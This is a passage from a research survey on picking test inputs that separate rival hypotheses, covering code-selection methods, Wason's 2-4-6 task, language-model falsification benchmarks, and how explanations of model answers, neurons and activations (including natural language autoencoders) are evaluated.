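He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, find inputs without a language model, using a method they call DiffCodeGen. It relies on coverage-guided fuzzing, a standard way to test software. A fuzzer makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that cause the program to run parts of its code that earlier inputs did not reach. DiffCodeGen fuzzes one of 18 candidate programs for a minute, then runs all 18 on the inputs it collected. The distance between two programs *p* and *q* is the share of these inputs *I* on which their results differ:

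$$d(p, q) = \frac{|\{x \in I : p(x) \neq q(x)\}|}{|I|}$$

This estimates the size of the disagreement region among the fuzzed inputs. The program then sorts the candidates into two clusters by distance and returns the most central member of the larger cluster.

On 511 programming problems, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 40.9% to 54.4%, and GPT-5 nano's from 88.5% to 91.2%. A version of Li and colleagues' method without public tests reached 47.7% with GPT-4o mini and took 9.9 hours, compared with 22 minutes for DiffCodeGen. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, fuzzing was less accurate than choosing by majority vote on generated tests, which scored 50.8% to DiffCodeGen's 47.9%.

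Fuzzing works well for exceptions that have their own branch in the code, because the fuzzer can detect when an input reaches that branch. If the exception appears only in a candidate that the fuzzer did not examine, the fuzzer has no such signal to guide it. Descriptions in words have no code to cover, but they often state their exceptions. Given "except South America", a tester, or a model that proposes inputs, can try a South American country and one just outside the continent.

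He and colleagues also have to deal with false disagreement, so they remove differences in line endings and trailing spaces before comparing outputs. Similarly, a tester should treat "Washington, D.C." and "Washington DC" as the same answer. They acknowledge that a correct program with random outputs may still look like an outlier.

Choosing between rival descriptions by taking the largest cluster would be risky. If the examples include no South American country, most of a model's attempts will probably be "returns the capital", and a vote would choose that description even if it is wrong for those countries. The number of candidates that agree partly reflects which descriptions the model tends to produce, so an actual output for Brazil is much better evidence.

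### Training a model to write discriminating tests

A language model may also get better at finding such inputs with practice. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs and tests together. In the first stage, they rewarded a test if a correct program passed it. In the second, they also required an incorrect program written by the same model to fail it. Starting with the second stage would have given a weak model almost no rewards to learn from.

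They then let each model write many programs, generate one test for each, and select the program that passed the most tests. Their analysis shows why both properties matter. Let *α* be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and let *δ* be the smallest share of tests that expose any particular incorrect program while the correct one passes. If *δ* is larger than *α*, the chance of selecting an incorrect program from *N* candidates after *K* independent tests satisfies:

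$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le (N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{K(\delta-\alpha)^2}{2}\right)$$

With 16 candidates and a gap of 0.2 between *δ* and *α*, this guarantee requires 286 tests to bring the risk below 5%. The experiments on TACO, a set of programming problems, used 16 tests, so the measured results are more informative than the bound. Without public tests, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of the problems on a single attempt and 35.4% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 attempts. For the untrained model, the same selection raised the rate from 14.4% to 18.7%. On LiveCodeBench, another problem set, selection raised the untrained model's score by 14.5 points and the trained model's by 11.8, though the trained model's final score was still higher.

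A tester who can run the target does not have to predict its output, so *α* is zero apart from any randomness in the target. The tester then only has to find inputs with a high *δ*.

### Images that two networks classify differently

Neural networks for vision allow a more direct search, because a program can gradually adjust an image to increase the disagreement between networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, used this method to compare networks as models of human vision. The networks correspond to the rival descriptions, and people's judgements are the outputs to explain.

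For networks *A* and *B* and two digits such as 3 and 7, they scored each image *x* by:

$$c(x) = \min\{p_A(3 \mid x),\ 1-p_A(7 \mid x),\ p_B(7 \mid x),\ 1-p_B(3 \mid x)\}$$

The score is high only if *A* is confident that the image contains a 3 and not a 7, and *B* is confident of the opposite. The program started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score. The researchers accepted images that reached 0.75. They would have preferred to maximize expected information gain, but considered this too difficult for large networks without strong assumptions.

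Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Nine networks trained on the digits differed clearly in how well they matched these ratings. The best match was a network that models what each digit looks like. The more common kind of network learns only to tell the digits apart, and many images made for two networks of that kind looked like noise to people, which counts against both networks.

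These methods compare different kinds of candidates, and only the first two in the table compare rules in words:

| Work | What the candidates are | Where the inputs come from | Who or what judges the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* | Rules in words | Selection by an information measure | The hidden rule |
| *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* | Rules in language and code, or products | A language model's proposals | The hidden rule, or the customer |
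| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Animals, or programs | A language model's proposals | A simulated player, or a reference program |
| Li and colleagues | Programs | A language model, for each pair | A language model |
| He and colleagues | Programs | Fuzzing | The largest cluster |
| Xu and colleagues | Programs | A trained language model | Predicted outputs |
| Golan and colleagues | Neural networks | Gradual changes to pixels | People |

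Most of the detailed figures therefore come from code and images, where running a candidate gives an exact result. When the description is in words, a person or model has to follow it and can make mistakes, so the gains may be smaller.

### Are synthesized inputs too unnatural to matter?

Golan and colleagues defend testing networks on images that started as random noise, even though nobody normally needs to classify such images and a network that fails on them may still work well in practice. They argue that networks trained on the same kind of images will mostly agree on new images of that kind, even if they rely on different features. For example, a network could tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones while professionals photograph wild animals. Unusual images could reveal this when ordinary photographs would not.

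Their results show that the choice of inputs affects which candidate looks best. In a second experiment, which used photographs of objects and had 60 participants, the network that best matched people overall was not the one that best matched them on ordinary photographs. No network matched people as well as people matched one another. The ordinary photographs are better for predicting everyday behaviour, while the synthetic images are more useful for learning which features a network relies on.

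A discriminating input is useful only if both descriptions imply a definite output for it. When the descriptions are in words, a strange input can fail this requirement. For example, "Returns the capital" implies no definite output for "xqzv". If the executor answers "undefined" under one description and asks for clarification under another, the difference comes from how it handles nonsense, not from the rules. Similarly, two correct programs may respond differently to an input that the specification does not allow.

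An input on which rival descriptions disagree can be rare but still natural. A request for the capital of France "for my records" is an ordinary sentence, even if only one request in 100,000 contains the phrase. A tester can keep the search realistic by looking through real requests for ones on which the descriptions disagree, or by choosing the most common of several equally informative inputs. Odd inputs also matter if someone might send them deliberately to cause a failure.

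Expected information gain also does not account for how common a disagreement is, so a tester may prefer to start with descriptions that differ on many everyday requests. For the same reason, a description's score on inputs selected for disagreement does not estimate its everyday accuracy. Choosing inputs adaptively complicates the statistics further.

### When every candidate leaves out the same exception

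Suppose the capital function has both the South American exception and the trigger "for my records", and none of the four descriptions mentions the trigger. The outputs for Brazil and Mexico leave only "except South America", whose weight of 1 means no uncertainty remains in the calculation. But that description is wrong about every request that contains "for my records" and asks about a country outside South America.

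The search could not have found the trigger even if someone had proposed the right input. All four descriptions predict "Paris" for "France, for my records", so that input has an expected information gain of 0 and the program chooses another. Adding more candidate inputs doesn't change this. The target would have answered "undefined", which contradicts all four descriptions, but the calculation assigns that outcome a probability of zero.

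The methods for code have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that at least one candidate is correct, and He and colleagues warn that their method may choose a wrong program with high confidence if most candidates share a misconception.

A more varied candidate set reduces the risk. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that asking for a "diverse, and representative" set of animals made the samples more varied. A measure of how well the samples separated the answers to 330 questions rose from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30. A tester can also have several models write descriptions, or ask for rules that involve features the current ones ignore.

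But a model is unlikely to include the phrase in a description without evidence that the phrase has an effect. To find such an exception, a tester has to try some inputs on which all the candidate descriptions agree.

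## Testing cases outside the current description

A tester with only one description left can test cases that it includes or cases that it excludes, but has no disagreement between descriptions to guide the choice. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied how people make this choice by giving 29 psychology students a small puzzle.

Peter Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers and wrote down a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

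Most students began with a more specific rule than the real one, such as "numbers that rise by two". A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and be told each time that the numbers fit. Any triple that rises by two would get the same answer, because the real rule accepts any increasing numbers. Trying 2, 4, 7 would show that the student's rule is too narrow, because that triple breaks it but still fits the real one.

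Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 21 got it eventually. The six had tried an average of eight triples before announcing a rule, while the 22 who first announced a wrong one had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no triple that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. More than half the time, when students were told their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted it, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

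### Which tests can refute a description

For decades, psychologists cited the puzzle as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support instead of counterevidence. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this was often the wrong diagnosis. They call a test positive if the hypothesis includes the case and negative if it excludes the case. Which kind can refute the hypothesis depends on how the set of cases it includes, *H*, relates to the set that the true rule includes, *R*. The table shows this for someone who believes that the rule is "numbers that rise by two":

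| *H* compared with *R* | Example of a true rule | Positive test that refutes *H* | Negative test that refutes *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Increasing numbers | None | 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Broader | Consecutive even numbers, rising | 1, 3, 5 does not fit | None |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 does not fit | 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Disjoint | Decreasing numbers | 6, 8, 10 does not fit | 6, 4, 2 fits |
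| Identical | Numbers that rise by two | None | None |

The disjoint case cannot arise in Wason's puzzle, because the student already knows that 2, 4, 6 fits both rules.

Wason had deliberately chosen a rule that makes positive tests useless. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who made only negative tests would have learned nothing. Testing the cases most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong is good advice in general. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish it from testing cases that the hypothesis excludes, which is good advice only when the hypothesis leaves out cases that the rule includes.

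### When positive tests are the better choice

A tester does not know *R*, but can often estimate how common the behaviour is. Let *z*⁺ be the chance that a random positive test refutes the hypothesis, and *z*⁻ the same chance for a random negative test. Klayman and Ha show that:

$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{P(R)}{P(H)} + \frac{1-P(H)}{P(H)}\,z^-$$

*P*(*R*) and *P*(*H*) are the shares of all cases that the true rule and the hypothesis include. If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that the two shares are equal, this becomes:

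$$z^+ = \frac{1-P(R)}{P(R)}\,z^-$$

Positive tests are then more likely to refute the hypothesis whenever the behaviour occurs in fewer than half of all cases.

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 requests, and a description of its refusals also picks out 100 requests, 80 of them correctly. A positive test uses one of the 100 requests the description picks out, and 20% of these refute it. A negative test uses one of the other 9,900. The model refuses only 20 of those, so a random negative test refutes the description about 0.2% of the time, and a random positive test is 99 times as likely to reveal a mistake.

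However, the positive tests won't reveal the 20 missed refusals. The efficient way to find them is to check whether the description covers requests that the model is known to have refused. Klayman and Ha call this a positive target test. Here, the description fails to cover 20 in 100 of those requests. The test requires a record of refusals, but it doesn't depend on guessing correctly what causes them.

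The choice of tests also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Someone screening for a contagious disease should worry more about missed cases than false alarms, and therefore re-examine people who tested negative. A tester who fears that a description has missed some dangerous behaviour has the same reason to test cases outside that description.

These calculations do not justify the students' choice of tests in Wason's puzzle, because "numbers that rise by two" covers far fewer triples than the true rule. Negative tests are necessary there, but most of them are uninformative too. Only about one in six random triples is increasing, and the rest, such as 6, 4, 2, get the "no" that "numbers that rise by two" predicts. Wason recommends a triple that resembles earlier successes but breaks the supposed rule. People make the same kind of small edit to build contrast sets.

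### Missing exceptions and oversized exceptions

The same analysis applies to the function that returns a country's capital, but "undefined" for South America. Let *H* be the countries for which a description predicts the capital, and *R* the 181 countries for which the function really returns it:

| Description | Countries in *H* | Positive tests that refute it | Negative tests that refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
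| Capital, no exception | 193 | 12 of 193 | There are no negative tests |
| Capital, except the Americas | 158 | 0 of 158 | 23 of 35 |
| Capital, except countries with Spanish as an official language | 173 | 3 of 173 | 11 of 20 |

A description that omits an exception is too broad, so a positive test can refute it, but only if the test uses a case from the exception. "Except the Americas" is too narrow because its exception is too large. A tester could confirm it on all 158 countries outside the Americas and would find the mistake only by trying a country like Mexico or Canada.

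Whether a test counts as positive depends on how the tester states the rule. Mexico is a negative test of "returns the capital outside the Americas" but a positive test of "returns 'undefined' in the Americas". The wording also affects how well people do. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues that used Wason's rule but called triples "DAX" if they fitted and "MED" if they did not. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but many more of them solved the puzzle, because they treated DAX and MED as separate rules and made positive tests of each. This suggests writing each exception in a task description as its own rule and testing inputs that it covers.

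The method does not help with a trigger that the description never mentions, such as the phrase "for my records". If the description is "returns the capital, except for South America", negative tests are requests about South American countries. These return "undefined" with or without the phrase, so they can never refute the description. Positive tests, which are requests about other countries, can refute it, but only if they contain the phrase. Agents that probe functions with planted exceptions face this problem, and advice to look for counterexamples does not help them decide where to look.

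### Language models and the number puzzle

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a larger version of Wason's puzzle. Each game started with a triple that fitted four possible rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, was told whether it fitted the hidden rule, and guessed again, for 45 rounds. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right. A program classed each test as positive if the proposed triple fitted the model's latest guess, and negative if it didn't.

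The paper tested eight models, three of them both with and without thinking mode (in which the model reasons at length before it answers), and counts these as eleven. Each of the eleven played 80 games and made more positive tests than negative ones, with between 14 and 72 negative tests for every 100 positive. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

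The researchers then tried two prompts based on experiments with people. One told the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that. The other used the DAX and MED labels and asked for a rule for each. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six set-ups with thinking mode:

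| Set-ups | Ordinary prompt | Opposites prompt | DAX and MED prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Over all eleven, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. Without thinking mode, the DAX and MED prompt made results worse. Two of the Qwen3 models then solved only the games in which their first guess was right, so testing did not help them.

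### Categories instead of numbers

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 puzzle with words, partly because models have probably read about the puzzle. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to find the category they belong to. In this example the answer is "animals", though the obvious guess might be "vertebrates". The player has up to 20 turns, and in each one either tests three new items or makes a guess. A second copy of the same model judges the answers.

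The best of the twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the 100 games, and the worst, GPT-5-Nano, solved 12%. Models whose tests were more often positive generally solved fewer games. The rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. For GPT-5.2-Chat, 27% of tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models not trained to reason at length.

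In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat started with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. It tested other sense organs and guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. It then tested a heart, a kidney and a lung, which its hypothesis excluded. All three fitted, and its next guess, "anatomical body parts", was correct.

But negative tests were not always enough. In another game the answer was "artifact", and the first items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. By the tenth turn, the model had learned that gears, springs and pulleys fitted while rocks, trees and rivers did not, but it never guessed "man-made objects". Instead it tried rules about syllables and spelling, including "contains the letter 'o'", wrongly claiming that "chair", "car" and "computer" all do. It ran out of turns, although nine of its 14 tests counted as negative. Of the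 games that GPT-5.2-Chat failed, 92% included at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, so some failures come from proposing poor hypotheses as well as from testing them badly.

### What the correlations leave open

Bertolazzi and colleagues built their games so that a player's first hypothesis would usually be too narrow. In a check of individual turns, it was too narrow more than half the time for almost all the models. The design therefore made negative tests the right choice. In games where the first hypothesis was usually too broad, the correlation would probably weaken or reverse.

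Jhaveri and colleagues also note that their hidden rules are generally broad, but some are not. The triple −27, 8, 27 fits both "exactly two odd numbers" and "at least one odd number". If the first is the rule and a model guesses the second, only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 can refute the guess. Their measure would still count that test as a sign of confirmation bias.

The difficulty of a game can also affect both the share of positive tests and whether the model wins. GPT-5.2-Chat made 20% positive tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation for the link between positive tests and losing. But models also made the largest share of positive tests in "artifact", which was by far the hardest category. They may test differently when they already have little idea of the answer.

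Thinking mode raised the largest Qwen3 model's success from 33% to 41%, even though the model's negative tests fell from 50 to 14 for every 100 positive tests. The gain clearly came from something other than more negative testing.

The prompt experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because the same model plays the same games under both prompts. However, the opposites prompt also explains how to interpret a test result, and it made most of the thinking models reason for longer. In a smaller experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and said that all were equally likely, so the models only had to choose from the list. The prompt roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger models, but one did no better and the other improved only from 77% to 79%. More negative tests may therefore matter most when a model has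 to think of the right rule itself.

The researchers also trained the largest Qwen3 model on tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt, but not on the guesses. Its success rate with the ordinary prompt rose from 41% to 64%. In a different puzzle, about which objects switch on a machine, it rose from 57% to 77%. The smallest model's success rate on the second puzzle rose only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

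These experiments do not include the newest models. In a related experiment, *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, Hugging Face, 2026) tested several models that were recent at the start of that year, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The models played a card game in which a hidden rule decides which cards are accepted. A round lasts up to 30 turns, an early correct guess earns more points, and each wrong guess loses two. Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 17.3 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. A perfect player would score less than 30, because some testing is always necessary.

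Each turn, the models also stated their current rule and their confidence in it. When they reported 80% confidence, the rule was often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was much better calibrated, but it typically kept testing for 4.6 turns after finding the right rule. For most of these models, high confidence in a description is a poor reason to stop testing it.

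## Near-miss inputs in scoring explanations of answers, neurons and activations

Wason's students kept confirming the rule "numbers that rise by two" because they kept trying triples that rose by two. A simulatability score measures how well a description lets someone predict a system's outputs. It can likewise be too high, because it depends on which inputs the predictor has to handle. The hardest are often near-miss inputs, which closely resemble the cases a description covers but fall outside them.

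### Explanations of answers

When a language model explains one of its answers, the explanation usually implies something about its answers to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered "no", so its explanation was misleading about how it answers related questions, even though what it said about Morocco was reasonable.

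This kind of test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets people predict the model's answers to related questions. A language model writes the related questions, and people decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. Let *C*\* be the questions for which it implies an answer. Chen and colleagues compute two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x \in C^*}\mathbb{1}[h(x) = M(x)]$$

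$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x \neq x'}\alpha(x, x')$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the answer people infer, *M*(*x*) is the model's actual answer, and *α* measures how similar two questions are. Generality is needed because an explanation could reach high precision by implying answers only to near-copies of the original question. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it applies to more varied questions.

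On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not improve precision. To check the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

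More recent studies instead measure how much the explanation improves a judge's predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used language models as judges. For a weaker judge, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 30.2 points on average, and justifications written after the answer raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

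The gains also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. When they added background facts to a question, the stronger judge was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, so it had less room to improve. The weaker judge was right 40.5% of the time. This is below 50%, apparently because judges could decline to predict. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from judges declining less often.

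*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used questions about Wikipedia passages. The follow-up was a second question about the same passage, chosen at random, and there were 1,204 such pairs. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, across three models:

| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
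| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning was far more useful than later justifications here, but Hong and Roth found almost no difference between the two. The tasks, models and follow-up questions all differed, so it is unclear which of them caused the discrepancy.

Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama. Questions that the models answer differently would better measure what the reasoning reveals about Llama. For longer outputs, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but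 left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers also describe small parts of a network, such as neurons and features. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds the activity from a few such patterns at a time. They typically give a language model the inputs with the highest activations, and it writes what those inputs have in common, such as "pets". A person or another model then judges how well the description matches the activations.

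Many studies show the judge only the most strongly activating inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this measures only recall, the share of active inputs that the description covers. If a neuron responds to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" both cover every active input, so both get a perfect score.

Suppose a test collection has 1,000 images: ten dogs, ten cats, 30 wild animals and 950 objects. The neuron is active only for the dogs and cats. A judge uses each description to predict whether the neuron is active, with these average accuracies:

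| Description | 20 active images | All 1,000 images | 20 active and 20 random inactive | 20 active and 20 wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 97% | 98.5% | 50% |
| Dog | 50% | 99% | 75% | 75% |

Adding 20 random inactive images barely lowers the score for "animal", because on average fewer than one of them shows a wild animal. When all 20 instead show wild animals, which are near-miss inputs for "pet", "animal" scores no better than guessing and falls below "dog".

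The scoring formula matters too. Let *A* be the set of inputs that activate the neuron and *D* the set that the description covers:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|D|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A \cup D|}$$

Precision here is the share of described inputs that activate the neuron, which is not the precision that Chen and colleagues use. IoU stands for intersection over union. AUC is the chance that the description ranks a random active input above a random inactive one, with ties counting half. The mean activation difference is the average activation on described inputs minus the average on all others. If the activation is 1 for pets and 0 otherwise, the 1,000 images give:

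| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

If the correct description is "pet", recall and AUC hardly distinguish it from the broader "animal", while precision and the mean activation difference hardly distinguish it from the narrower "dog". IoU and correlation penalize both mistakes.

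Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with correct labels marking the inputs that contain the concept, then deletes half of them at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels instead, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC, which summarizes precision at different levels of recall. Recall, AUC and the mean activation difference failed, and so did scoring on a mix of top-activating and random inputs.

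The researchers describe these checks as necessary but not sufficient. Randomly added labels also differ from real near-misses, which share some property with the correct cases. A metric that passes the checks can still give "animal" a high score if the test data contain no wild animals.

Computing a correlation over all inputs is expensive when people supply the labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at about $600 for one description of one neuron. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no example of a rare concept. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, the reweighting method that Wu and Hilton applied to rare outputs. Their sample favoured images that an image model rated as likely to contain the concept and that strongly activated the neuron. This reached the same accuracy with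 about a thirtieth of the labels.

The people labelling images also made mistakes about 13% of the time. In the pet example, one rater with that error rate would mislabel about 127 of the 980 other images as pets, more than six times the number of real pets. Combining several ratings with the image model's guess reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

Even with a fixed metric, the choice of test inputs can change the scores a great deal. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined about 250 features in each of two language models, using four scores:

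- Simulation is the correlation between the activations a judge predicts for each token and the real ones.
- Detection measures how well a judge separates texts that activate the feature from random texts that do not.
- Fuzzing measures whether a judge can tell if the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- Purity measures whether high activations occur only for the described concept.

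The researchers varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices caused more variation in every score than the type of sparse autoencoder did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores, so most of their instability came from other choices, mainly the choice of inputs.

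On the smaller model, the problem was not visible in the mean detection scores, which stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But under simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Some differences between collections may be real, because a feature can respond to program code and not to encyclopedia articles. But the differences between two collections of general web text were also large, and this explanation is less likely for them.

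### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces features that still need descriptions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces the text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work together. The verbalizer receives an activation *h*, here the whole list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text, and writes a few short paragraphs *z* about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction *R*(*z*):

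$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2 \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation *h̄*, and 1 if reconstruction is perfect. Both models are first trained on Claude's summaries of text, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to good reconstructions, and FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

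Anthropic has used NLAs to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. However, NLA text often contains made-up details. For a passage about a dynasty, it might include a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details usually fit the passage's theme, so the researchers look for repeated themes instead of trusting single claims.

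The training objective does not require the text to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a library's catalogue number identifies a book without describing it.

Some evidence suggests that the content of an NLA's text matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA's text about a poem, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but object that the result of a similar experiment about rewards does not establish whether the altered state is a belief,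 a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

### Identification against discrimination

The same distinction applies to the texts used to test an NLA. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates identification, matching a text to the right activation, from discrimination, telling a true account of an activation from a false one. To score an account *c*, the study runs it through the NLA's own reconstructor and measures how closely the result points in the same direction as the real activation:

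$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

For each of 40 conversations, the study treated the NLA's original text as the true account and compared its score with the scores of eight accounts written for other conversations. It then repeated the comparison with rival accounts that each contained one false claim. One rival changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright".

| Alternative account | How often the true account scored higher |
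|---|---|
| Account of another activation | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| Same account with one false claim | 60.2% |
| Same account with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The 60.2% rate comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the true rate could be no better than chance (50%) or well above it. If the true rate is 60.2%, a study would need about 118 conversations to have an 80% probability of distinguishing it from 50%. Denamganaï also tested only one NLA checkpoint, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so other NLAs may do better or worse.

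The contrast between the two tasks is much clearer than the exact rate. A false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while an account from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase with no false claims increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim. When the reconstructor was used to match accounts to 40 activations, it was about 95% accurate both with the original accounts and with those containing a false claim.

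Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor should do at least as well as a human reader, because it trained with the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation. But the scoring rule may discard useful information. In a related test with harmless rewordings, a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output separated originals from altered texts 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine score. Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on the false claims.

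The test also depends on the NLA's original text being true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims of four released NLAs against the source texts. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and the highest figure was for a Qwen model of the same size. If the original claim is already false and is replaced with another false claim, there is no reason to expect better reconstruction from either version. The 60.2% result may therefore partly reflect errors in the original texts.

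Lek and colleagues also used hard negatives, wrong alternatives chosen to resemble the right one. They built 658 pairs of closely related texts, and the two texts in each pair gave different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A language model answered the question using either the matching NLA text *z* or the one for the paired source, *z*′, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer *y*:

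$$\text{separation} = \log\frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}$$

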